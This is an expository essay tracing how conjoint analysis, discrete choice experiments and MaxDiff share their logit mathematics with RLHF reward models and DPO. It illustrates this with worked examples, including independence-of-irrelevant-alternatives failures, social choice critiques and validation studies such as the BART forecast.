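# Conjoint analysis and discrete choice models as antecedents of preference learning for AI

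## How conjoint analysis, discrete choice experiments and MaxDiff measure trade-offs

Conjoint analysis, discrete choice experiments and MaxDiff are survey methods that measure how much people value one thing relative to another. Companies use them to design and price products, and economists use them to value things that have no market price, such as a cleaner river or a shorter wait for surgery. Someone choosing a credit card, for example, cares about the annual fee, the rebate and the insurance, and will give up some of one to get more of another. When asked how many dollars of fee the insurance is worth, most people make up an unreliable figure, but they can usually say which of two cards they would take. In all three methods, researchers therefore collect judgements about whole options and infer the values that would explain them.

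Developers of AI language models face this problem too, since people find it hard to write down what makes a response good but much easier to say which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a network that scores responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that get high scores.

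These methods share a few terms. Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. Only differences in utility affect choices, so the zero point is arbitrary. An attribute is a feature of the option, such as a credit card's annual fee, and a level is a value the attribute can take, such as $20. A level's part-worth is the utility it contributes. In the simplest and by far the most common model, the card's utility is the sum of the part-worths of its levels.

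### Conjoint analysis

The name "conjoint analysis" goes back to a 1964 paper on "conjoint measurement" by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey. Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end, but preferences can't be combined that way. Luce and Tukey showed that a ranking can be enough to measure them. Suppose a person ranks every combination of several fees and several rebates. If the ranking meets certain conditions, each fee and each rebate can be given a number so that adding the two numbers for each combination reproduces the ranking. These numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

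One condition, independence, requires that a person who prefers a $20 fee to a $50 fee when neither card pays a rebate also prefer it when both cards pay 1%. Another, double cancellation, involves three levels of each attribute, here fees a, b and c and rebates x, y and z. If the person ranks (a, y) above (b, x) and (b, z) above (c, y), they must also rank (a, z) above (c, x). If the letters also stand for the numerical values of the levels, the first two rankings mean that a + y > b + x and b + z > c + y. Adding these inequalities and cancelling b and y gives a + z > c + x, which is the third ranking.

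Paul Green of the Wharton School and Vithala Rao brought conjoint measurement into marketing in 1971. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled their article as a first attempt to apply the technique to preferences in market research. The two had been working with statistical maps that place brands closer together when consumers see them as more similar. These maps were hard to act on because a manufacturer could not tell from a brand's position which ingredient or price to change. In conjoint methods, the researcher chooses the attributes in advance, so the results concern things the manufacturer controls. Green and Rao mainly took from Luce and Tukey the idea that the values people place on separate features can be inferred from their judgements of whole products. Luce and Tukey's axioms, at least one of which people's rankings generally violate, became less important as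 practice developed.

The questions put to respondents also changed. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes how the earliest software, Monanova, took rankings and searched for part-worths that would reproduce the order. Users soon learned that they could ask for ratings instead and run an ordinary regression with a 0-or-1 variable for each level, where each variable's coefficient is that level's part-worth. In the 1980s some analysts stopped using ratings and asked respondents to pick one of several competing products. Choosing is closer to what a buyer does, but a choice gives less information than a rating because it shows only which option came first. Choice surveys are therefore demanding, and a respondent may face ten or more scenarios, each with eight or more brands.

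Green and colleagues describe a study of credit cards that used the ratings version of conjoint analysis. The researchers chose 12 attributes with two to six levels each, 35 levels in all. The attributes included the annual fee (six levels from $0 to $100), the cash rebate (three levels), acceptance by merchants (four levels) and a discount on the airport limousine. These levels combine into 186,624 different cards. The researchers used 64 of them, less than 0.04%, and showed each respondent only eight. In such studies, respondents sort the cards by preference and then rate each one from 0 to 100 for how likely they would be to take it.

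So few cards suffice because the model is additive. If the utility of a card is the sum of its part-worths, researchers don't need to estimate a separate value for each of the 186,624 possible cards. One level of each attribute can serve as the zero, which leaves 35 − 12 = 23 part-worths and a baseline to estimate. Sixty-four cards are more than enough to estimate these 24 numbers, provided that the attributes vary independently across the cards. A selection of cards with this property is a type of fractional factorial design.

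In a smaller example, a card either has or lacks each of three features: a rebate, purchase insurance and a medical referral line. There are eight possible cards, but respondents need to rate only four: one with the rebate alone, one with the insurance alone, one with the referral line alone, and one with all three. Two of these cards have the rebate and two lack it, and each pair includes the insurance once and the referral line once. The part-worth of the rebate is therefore the average rating of the cards with it minus the average rating of the cards without it, because the effects of the other two features cancel.

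Suppose that the additive assumption is false, and that the insurance and the referral line together are worth 10 rating points more than the sum of their separate values. Only the card with all three features has both, so only its rating rises by 10 points. That card is one of the two with a rebate, so the rebate's estimated value is 5 points too high, even though the rebate plays no part in the interaction. Nothing in the four ratings would reveal the mistake. The real study could plausibly contain similar interactions, since a cash rebate on all purchases should be worth more on a card that department stores accept. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, object that the vast majority of published conjoint studies use designs that assume there are no such interactions and provide no way to test that assumption. They add that estimates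 of what people would pay can change a great deal when the true utility is not additive.

Eight ratings cannot determine 23 part-worths for one person, so the credit-card study used a hybrid design in which respondents also rated the levels and the importance of each attribute directly. This is slightly at odds with the premise that people cannot state their trade-offs, but Green and colleagues use the two kinds of rating for different purposes. The direct ratings mostly determine the spacing of levels within one attribute (whether a $20 fee feels closer to $0 or to $50). The ratings of whole cards correct the weight of one attribute against another, where answers to direct questions are least reliable.

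An analyst can add up part-worths to get the utility of any card, including cards no respondent saw, and simulate how buyers would divide among them. New Jersey and New York used this method, with seven attributes, to survey over 3,000 people about EZ-Pass, their electronic toll system. The 1992 forecast was that 49% would use it, and seven years later 44% did. That is impressive, but Green and colleagues selected the case from their own work, and one good forecast is little evidence of how well the method does on average.

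### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment people choose among designed options, and the analyst fits the answers with a random utility model. The model treats each option as having a systematic utility V, which depends on its attributes, and a random term, which covers whatever the researcher has left out as well as the person's own inconsistency. The person picks the option with the highest sum. Since the researcher cannot see the random terms, the model predicts probabilities. Under one convenient assumption about how those terms vary, the chance of choosing option i from a set of options is

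P(i) = exp V(i) / [sum of exp V(j) over every option j in the set].

This is the conditional logit, which economists owe to Daniel McFadden. With only two options it reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)])).

In an invented example, each dollar of annual fee lowers a card's utility by 0.02, and a 1% rebate raises it by 0.6. The rebate is therefore worth 0.6 / 0.02 = $30 a year, so adding both the rebate and a $30 fee leaves the card's utility unchanged. If people choose between a $30 card with the rebate and a $20 card without it, the first has a utility of −0.02 × 30 + 0.6 = 0 and the second −0.02 × 20 = −0.4. The difference is 0.4, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) is about 0.60, so people choose the $30 card about 60% of the time. They would always choose it if only the systematic part of utility mattered, because it offers a $30 benefit for an extra $10, but the random terms lead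 them to choose the $20 card about 40% of the time.

If both coefficients double, to −0.04 and 1.2, the rebate is still worth $30, but people now choose the more expensive card 69% of the time. The larger coefficients might belong to people who care more about everything on the card, or to people with the same priorities who answer more carefully. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using choices alone, because the estimated coefficients are inversely proportional to the spread of the random term. Louviere and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw coefficients between groups or settings. In a simple model like this one, the ratio of two coefficients can still be compared because the spread cancels, so researchers often report results as willingness to pay.

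### MaxDiff

Many questions about priorities do not involve products with attributes at all. A researcher may simply have a list of twenty advertising claims, or fifteen worries about food, and want to know which matter most. The obvious approach is to ask for a rating of each item. But rating scales are "plagued by low discrimination among items", according to Sawtooth Software's *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, because respondents tend to call nearly everything important. (Sawtooth sells software for the alternative, so it has an interest in saying so, but the complaint is a common one.)

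Jordan Louviere devised that alternative in 1987 at the University of Alberta. Respondents see a few items at a time, usually four or five, and name the best and the worst, or the most and the least important. They repeat this with different subsets, using a balanced design in which every item appears equally often and meets every other item equally often. Respondents are also asked for the worst item because first choices reveal very little about the bottom of the list. Louviere, Flynn and Marley describe the method in *Best-Worst Scaling* as an extension of paired comparison to larger sets. Market researchers mostly know it as MaxDiff and took it up widely after Sawtooth released software for it, according to the book's opening chapter, *Introduction and overview of the book*.

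One of the first published applications dealt with food safety, which polls had shown people were very worried about. Adam Finn and Louviere pointed out in 1992 that officials would find such a result hard to use, because it does not show how much the issue matters in practice or what action would relieve the concern. They ran a low-cost study to find out what citizens wanted a government department to do. Researchers still use the method in this area. *Investigating heterogeneity in food risk perceptions* sorts people into six groups with different views of which food risks are the greatest, and experts and the lay public fall into those groups in different proportions.

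If a person names A as best and D as worst among items A, B, C and D, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. These two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, all except B against C. With five items, two answers settle seven of the ten pairs.

The standard model gives each item a utility u and treats the answer as a choice of one ordered pair, a best item b and a worst item w:

P(b, w) = exp(u(b) − u(w)) / [sum of exp(u(j) − u(k)) over every ordered pair of different items j and k].

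The method is called "maximum difference" because people are more likely to name a pair of items as best and worst when the gap between them is wider. Four items form 12 ordered pairs. If their utilities are 1, 0, 0 and −1, people pick the top item as best and the bottom item as worst about 34% of the time, against 8% if they answered at random. Probably nobody compares 12 pairs in their head. Virtually all the people who told the method's developers how they answer said that they choose the best and worst items in two steps, in either order. Much of the available software assumes that people choose the best item first. It multiplies the probability of that choice, from an ordinary logit, by the probability of choosing the worst of the remaining items, from a logit with the signs of the utilities reversed. With the same four utilities, this version gives 31%, so the two models differ little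 here.

MaxDiff avoids a well-known problem with ratings. Some people rate everything between 8 and 10, while others keep to the middle of the scale. These habits vary between cultures, so a difference in average ratings may reflect only a difference in how people use numbers. A best–worst answer contains no number, so these habits can't affect it. Respondents still differ in consistency, and a careless respondent's utilities will look flatter than a careful one's, as in the credit-card example.

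The same feature also makes the scores purely relative. Adding 5 to every utility leaves each difference u(b) − u(w) unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Someone who thinks all fifteen food risks are grave will give the same answers as someone who thinks they are all trivial, if both put them in the same order with the same gaps. An item at the top of the list may therefore still not matter much to anyone. When a researcher needs to know whether items pass a threshold, such as the line between unimportant and important, Sawtooth Software recommends an anchored version that locates the threshold on the same scale.

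### The dispute over the name

Green and colleagues treat choice-based conjoint as one member of the conjoint family. Louviere and colleagues think this is a mistake, mainly because the methods treat error differently. Luce and Tukey's theory applies to rankings that obey its axioms exactly. When someone's ranking breaks an axiom, the theory can't be used to tell whether the person slipped or the model is wrong. Traditional conjoint analysis filled this gap with regression, but a regression's error term only describes how ratings scatter around the fitted values. It gives no rule for how often a card rated 70 would beat a card rated 63 in an actual market. The random term in a random utility model provides that rule. If the term is very large, all options get roughly equal shares, and if it is very small, the best option gets nearly everything.

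Louviere and colleagues also object that a conjoint survey may ask people to rank a Ferrari, a Hummer and a Rolls-Royce even if they can't afford any of them. The ranking would be valid conjoint data, but it would not measure demand. A proper choice experiment includes at least one option that the person could take, often "none of these".

Choice-based conjoint can be treated as the same method as a discrete choice experiment because, once respondents choose among profiles and the analyst fits a conditional logit, the questionnaire, data and estimates are identical under either name. The two traditions do have separate origins. As Sawtooth Software's *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis* acknowledges, conjoint methods came from Luce and Tukey, and choice methods came from econometrics. But Green and colleagues trace choice-based conjoint to McFadden's 1974 paper, so they are not claiming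 a different theory for it. Louviere and colleagues say that many studies labelled conjoint are really discrete choice experiments, which implies that the label does not harm the statistics.

Louviere and colleagues have the stronger argument in the remaining disagreement, which is about ratings. A part-worth in rating points, unlike one from a logit, needs an extra assumption before it can predict a choice. Rankings fall in between, because an analyst can break them into implied choices (the first card out of three, then the second out of the remaining two) and fit those with a random utility model.

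### Estimating part-worths for each respondent

Early choice-based studies had to pool everyone's answers and estimate one set of part-worths for the whole sample, because a dozen choices from one person are too few to estimate that person's couple of dozen part-worths. Pooling hides differences between respondents. If half of them love airport clubs and half would pay to avoid them, the average part-worth is near zero, and the analyst may conclude that nobody cares about the clubs.

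Hierarchical Bayes, which spread through the field in the 1990s, addresses this problem by using the whole sample to help estimate what an individual's answers leave uncertain. In the lower layer of the model, each respondent has their own part-worths and chooses according to a logit. In the upper layer, those part-worths vary across the population, usually following a normal distribution whose mean and spread the analyst estimates at the same time. A logit with coefficients that vary in this way is called a mixed logit. Each person's estimate combines their own answers with the population distribution, and the answers get more weight when they are more informative.

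Suppose the part-worth of the rebate averages 0.6 in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One respondent's choices alone suggest 1.4, with a standard error of 0.5. The two sources are equally precise, so the estimate is about halfway between them, at 1.0. A second respondent's choices also suggest 1.4, but they are erratic and the standard error is 1.0. Those choices therefore get a weight of one fifth, and the estimate is 0.76. This arithmetic is only approximate for a logit, so the software uses simulation. It draws plausible part-worths for every respondent given the current guess about the population, then redraws the population's mean and spread given those part-worths. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the draws.

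This makes someone who differs sharply from the majority and answers only ten questions look more like the majority than they are, and the bell curve makes the distortion worse if the population consists of a few distinct groups. Latent class models, an older approach, assume such groups and estimate one set of part-worths for each. In 1999, Green and Krieger worked with Terry Vavra on a third approach, which leaves the rest of the sample out of each person's estimates and brings back the direct ratings of attributes to make up for the missing information.

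## The shared mathematics, from Thurstone to reward models

The logit formula used to analyze discrete choice experiments depends on an assumption about the random part of utility. Researchers in psychology, statistics and economics took nearly fifty years to identify that assumption, and the first of them started with a different one.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people consider different crimes. He supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person thinks about it, that these impressions follow a normal distribution, and that the person names whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions are independent and all have standard deviation s, then

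P(A over B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / [s√2]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Items that are far apart nearly always come out in the same order, while close ones often swap, so a table of win rates contains information about distances as well as order.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler formula in 1952. Each item has a positive strength w, and A beats B with probability w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]. Setting w = exp(u), where u is the item's utility, makes this probability the logistic function of the utility difference. In practice, the model is hard to distinguish from Thurstone's. For example, if both models give A a 75% chance of beating B, tripling the utility difference raises the chance to 96% under Bradley–Terry and 98% under Thurstone.

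In 1959 Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. This axiom is called Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If it holds, one can use any option as a reference and define each option's strength as its odds against that reference. Since the probabilities sum to one, each option's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of all available options.

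The economist Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that choices obeying Luce's axiom could come from people who maximize a utility with a random part. Thurstone had placed the randomness in the person's mind, while economists also used it to cover whatever the researcher had failed to observe. McFadden then made utility a function of an option's attributes, so that the model could predict choices among options nobody had yet seen. Reward models depend on the same step, because they have to score responses that nobody has compared.

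### Why Gumbel errors give a logit

The logit follows if the random terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Normally distributed terms give Thurstone's model instead, as Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

Suppose that the random term of option i equals t. Option i wins if the random term of every other option j is below t + V(i) − V(j). Because the terms are independent, the chance of this is the product of exp(−exp(−[t + V(i) − V(j)])) over the other options. The next step is to multiply by the Gumbel density of t, which is exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)), and integrate over all values of t:

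P(i) = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−S exp(−t)) dt,

where S is the sum of exp(V(j) − V(i)) over every option, including i itself. Substituting z = exp(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−Sz) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom by exp V(i) gives exp V(i) divided by the sum of exp V(j) over every option, which is the conditional logit.

There is little psychological reason to think people's errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Its main appeal is that the integral has a simple answer, whereas with normal errors and many options an analyst has to approximate the integral numerically.

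The formula confirms that the zero point of utility is arbitrary, since adding a constant c to every utility multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c), which cancels. It also accounts for the credit-card example, in which stronger preferences and more careful answers looked the same. If all the random terms are μ times as large, dividing every utility and every random term by μ does not change which option comes out on top, so

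P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)] / μ)).

However many choices the analyst collects, they reveal only the ratio V/μ.

### The reward model as a logit

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked them to pick the clip in which better things happened. A network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's utility was the sum of these rewards, much as a credit card's utility is the sum of its part-worths.

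With language models, people compare two responses to a prompt x, and the network gives each response y a reward r(x, y). Call the preferred response y_w and the other y_l. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the person's answer is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm, averaging and reversing the sign gives

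Loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is the standard loss for reward models and the negative log-likelihood of a binary logit. An econometrician fitting a conditional logit to the same comparisons would minimize the same expression, with a weighted sum of attributes in place of the neural network. If the network scores the preferred response 0.4 higher than the other, it gives that choice a probability of 0.60 and the loss is 0.51, compared with 0.91 if it scores the preferred response 0.4 lower.

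In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) derived their loss from a four-option logit. Labelers picked the best of four texts, which let them compare more texts for each prompt they read. In early experiments, the team had asked for numerical scores, but people found it hard to give consistent ones. Market researchers had run into much the same difficulty.

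Christiano and colleagues modified the logit by assuming that 10% of answers were random. In a standard logit, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in utility grows, but a human rater can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Their assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

### The second logit, and DPO

Developers next train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with. A policy π is a rule that gives each response a probability, and the starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. Developers maximize

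average reward − β KL(π, π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under π, of log(π / π_ref), and β sets the price of moving away. For a given prompt, let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

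This is another conditional logit, with r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) as the utility. Suppose the reference model gives a good response 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and the good one's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response 40% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it gives it almost always.

The first logit describes how inconsistently people choose, while the second describes how the developer wants the language model to behave. In the second, β is a setting rather than an estimate of anything about people. Economists also have models of this second kind. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) links it to "perturbed utility", in which a person maximizes expected reward minus a penalty that can represent a limited capacity to process information.

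The undetermined scale affects how strongly the penalty acts, because noisier labels shrink the fitted rewards, and halving every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. The amount of noise can vary a lot. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons, but they agreed with their hired labelers on only 38% for sentiment and 46% for one kind of summary. Guessing would give 25%. They rescaled rewards to a variance of 1, and Christiano and colleagues also fixed the standard deviation. Fixing the scale keeps noise from changing the strength of the penalty, but it discards information about how consistent people were.

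Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the two logits and needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the best policy for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is impractical because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is a constant that cancels when people compare two responses to that prompt. Putting this reward into the reward-model loss gives

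Loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

DPO still fits a binary logit by maximum likelihood, but the utility of a response is now β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the language model and its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. The equivalence they showed between DPO and the two-stage method concerns exact optima, so the two may produce different language models from a finite set of comparisons.

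### Ancestor or relative?

Reward models seem to share their mathematics with conjoint analysis without having been derived from it. Christiano and colleagues credit their choice rule to Bradley and Terry, Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, and compare it to Arpad Elo's chess ratings. They cite no work by Thurstone or McFadden and none on conjoint analysis. They cite earlier work in machine learning, especially by Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and their co-authors, for the idea of learning rewards from comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues follow Christiano and colleagues, while Rafailov and colleagues cite Bradley–Terry and its extension to rankings, the Plackett–Luce model.

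Luce helped to found conjoint measurement, but choice-based conjoint took its statistical model, the logit, from McFadden, who had built on Luce's earlier work on choice. Conjoint analysis and reward models therefore both descend from the work of Thurstone, Bradley, Terry and Luce.

Reference lists can't rule out indirect influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces DPO back to McFadden through the econometrics of sequential decisions. The mathematics supports this link better than the history does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rawat and the economist John Rust (2026), describes how econometricians and machine-learning researchers independently arrived at similar formulas for inferring preferences from sequences of decisions. AI researchers now make the connection to economics more openly. Zeng and colleagues introduce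 the reward model through discrete choice, and Stanford University's *Human Preference Models* teaches McFadden and Luce as background (although it lists the title of McFadden's conditional logit paper under Luce's name).

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace a different history, from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham and expected-utility theory to control engineering. They cite Bradley and Terry but not Thurstone, Luce or McFadden. They worry about the assumptions RLHF inherited that all preferences can be quantified, that they stay stable, and that one function can represent many people. Control engineers could often define success exactly, for example as minimal energy use, but nobody can define a good conversation that exactly.

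Some of these doubts apply less to random utility models, which allow for inconsistent answers and estimate how common they are. The doubt about combining different people's preferences is more serious. Lambert and colleagues also ask whether paid labelers express their own values or follow instructions. Christiano and colleagues, for example, told contractors to judge a hopping robot first by how far it moved to the right, and to use its height only to break ties. The resulting data mostly reflect the researchers' priorities, which involve almost no trade-off between distance and height.

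### What reward modelling does differently

A conjoint researcher chooses the attributes and varies them independently, so each part-worth has a clear meaning. In a language model's responses, the features are already correlated, and the reward model learns whatever predicts the labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization tasks, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying makes it easy to be accurate, but the researchers suspected that some labelers also used it as a quick sign of accuracy. A designed experiment could have varied copying and accuracy separately.

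Conjoint researchers collect many answers from each respondent and often estimate part-worths for each person. RLHF developers usually pool the labels and fit one reward function, which can bias the result when people disagree systematically.

The biggest difference is probably in how researchers use the fitted utilities. A market researcher forecasts choices among a few products, and moderate errors in the utilities lead to moderate errors in the forecast. In RLHF, training searches for responses with the highest reward, so it favours responses that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the policy's output close to the kind of text that people judged. Ziegler and colleagues also collected new labels as the policy changed, which helped with summaries but made little difference in the simpler style tasks.

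### When the irrelevant alternatives are relevant

Under Luce's axiom, if people choose A over B at 2:1 and B over C at 3:1, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 6:3:1, so people must choose A over C at 6:1. Thurstone's model gives about 6.4:1, so the two models hardly differ for pairs. The axiom causes more problems when people choose from larger sets.

In the standard example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under the logit, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay at 1:1, and the two buses must have equal shares, so each option is predicted to get one third. In reality, the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split, giving 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. The logit fails because it gives each bus its own independent random term, even though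 a person who dislikes one bus will dislike the other.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) apply this to text in *RLHF and IIA*. Suppose a language model is guessing someone's favourite pet, and equal numbers of people prefer dogs and cats. Adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but a logit model with equal rewards lowers the share of "dog" from one half to one third. Such near-duplicates are common in text because almost any answer can be paraphrased.

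This can reward a language model for producing the less popular answer. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another. Annotators choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. To match these shares, the reward model has to score the unpopular answer higher than each popular one by log(4/3), or about 0.29. With only one answer of each kind, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the popular answer gets the higher reward.

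In Xu and colleagues' model, the bias grows as the language model gives the popular kind of answer more often, because those answers then compete with one another. If 80% of the language model's answers are of the popular kind and annotators see four answers, the formula implies that about 66% of people must prefer that kind for it to get the higher reward.

Xu and colleagues also tested this on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who picked an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs almost always scored the GPT-4 answers higher. When each training question had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model favoured the GPT-3.5 answers, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%.

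The experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators, so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it does. Reward models and DPO are vulnerable only when annotators choose among three or more responses, and pairs are the most common format. Ziegler and colleagues did have annotators choose among four, though their texts may not have fallen into such neat groups. Another method, inclusive learning, uses the log-probability of a response as its reward and can fail even with pairs. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the popular answer has 10 possible phrasings and the unpopular one has 100, the trained model gives the popular answer only 13% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. Long answers can be phrased in more ways, so this method would tend to favour them.

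Econometricians have two main repairs. In a nested logit, the analyst groups similar options and allows their random terms to be correlated, so the blue bus takes passengers mainly from the red one. In a mixed logit, tastes vary across people, and those who like one bus tend to like the other. Suppose the utility of "dog" is 3 higher than that of "cat" and "feline" for half the population, and 3 lower for the other half. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" then reduces the share of "dog" across the whole population only from 50% to 47%.

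Both repairs need more work before they can be applied to text. An analyst can easily group two buses, but an open-ended prompt has no fixed list of answers, so a developer would need some measure of similarity in meaning. A mixed logit is more promising. Xu and colleagues describe a "soft choice model" with the same form, but they leave designing a better training algorithm to future work. Estimating a mixed logit well would require several choices from each annotator and a record of who made them. Developers would then have to decide how to weigh different people's rewards when training a single language model.

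### Arrow's condition of the same name

Critics of RLHF who work on social choice, the theory of how groups combine their preferences, use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition. Their condition, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, applies to rules that turn individual rankings into a group decision. It requires the group's choice between A and B to depend only on how each individual ranks A against B.

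*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF violates this condition because it behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. In the paper's example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If red and blue are the only options, blue wins 3 to 2. With green included, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

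A reward model can satisfy Luce's condition but violate Arrow's. Once its rewards are fixed, the odds between red and blue don't depend on what else is available, but the rewards themselves depend on how each colour did against green. Xu and colleagues object that RLHF assumes Luce's condition, which people's choices don't satisfy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that RLHF violates Arrow's condition, which a good voting rule should satisfy. A mixed logit could help with the first problem but would not settle the second, because it describes how people differ without providing a rule for combining their preferences.

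## Tests of choice models on commuters, voters and language models

A choice model can fit one dataset well and still predict poorly when the options or the people change. McFadden's team gave his logit model an unusually public test of this in the 1970s by using it to forecast demand for a railway that had not yet opened.

### The BART forecast

In 1970, city planners mostly used gravity models, in which travel between two zones of a city grew with the zones' size and fell with the travel time between them. In a 2002 essay for Access Magazine, McFadden recalled that these models gave planners little help in predicting the effects of a new railway. He proposed modelling each person's choice instead. With a conditional logit, his team could calculate the utility of a trip on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) from its cost and duration before anyone had ridden it.

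The team fitted the model to 771 commuters before the railway opened. Each minute of transit time lowered utility by 0.0259. The team divided the price of a trip by the commuter's wage per minute to express it in minutes of pay, and each minute of pay lowered utility by 0.0284. Since 0.0259 / 0.0284 = 0.91, the commuters valued transit time at 91% of their wage. Someone who earned 10 cents a minute would have paid about 91 cents to save ten minutes in transit.

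A technical account of the project gives its forecast of BART's share of work trips as 6.4%, and McFadden's later essay gives 6.3%. The actual share in 1975, with BART running, was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%, which McFadden attributed to a loose use of gravity models and some enthusiasm for BART.

The model was less accurate than the match suggests. The forecast had wide standard errors, so the team was lucky to come so close. The model also overpredicted the use of public transport overall. McFadden wrote that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was available. Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) could have contributed to the error about buses, much as in the red-bus example, because a railway probably competes more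 with buses than with cars. McFadden does not make this connection in his essay.

It was still a demanding test, because the team made its forecast in advance and the railway was new to the area. But the data came from real commuting choices, so the result provides little evidence about surveys in which people choose between imaginary options.

### Survey answers and Swiss votes

Researchers can rarely observe the same kind of decision both in a survey and in real life, but some Swiss municipalities used to hold votes on individual citizenship applications, in which voters received a short description of each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked survey respondents about hypothetical immigrants who varied on the same attributes. They then compared each attribute's effect on support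 in the survey with its effect in the votes.

The survey designs recovered the real effects well, and a paired conjoint design, in which respondents saw profiles of two immigrants side by side, came closest. Hainmueller and colleagues report that its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the votes. The surveys took place years after the votes, so any change in attitudes in between would have affected the comparison.

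The Swiss study was also a favourable case for surveys, because voters and respondents worked from similar lists of facts and voting demanded almost nothing of the voter. Intentions tend to predict behaviour less well when acting is risky or partly outside a person's control, according to *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025). Möller and Petzold report in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* that other comparisons between survey answers and behaviour have had very mixed results. The Swiss study therefore supports using conjoint surveys for judgements about other people more than for forecasting expensive purchases.

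It also compared average effects, which can hide opposite tastes, as in the airport-club example. Developers usually fit a single reward function to everyone's labels, which can also hide opposite tastes.

### Why strong preferences count for too little

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) found in *The Sign Estimator* that, when people's utilities differ, this single function generally doesn't recover the average utility across the population, the usual measure of welfare in utilitarian economics.

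Suppose 70% of people value an option at +1 and 30% value it at −10, compared with an alternative that everyone values at zero. The option's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so it is bad for the population as a whole. Under a logit model, people in the majority choose it 73.1% of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so it wins 0.7 × 0.731 = 51.2% of comparisons overall. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives it a utility of log(0.512 / 0.488), or about 0.05, and therefore ranks it above the alternative.

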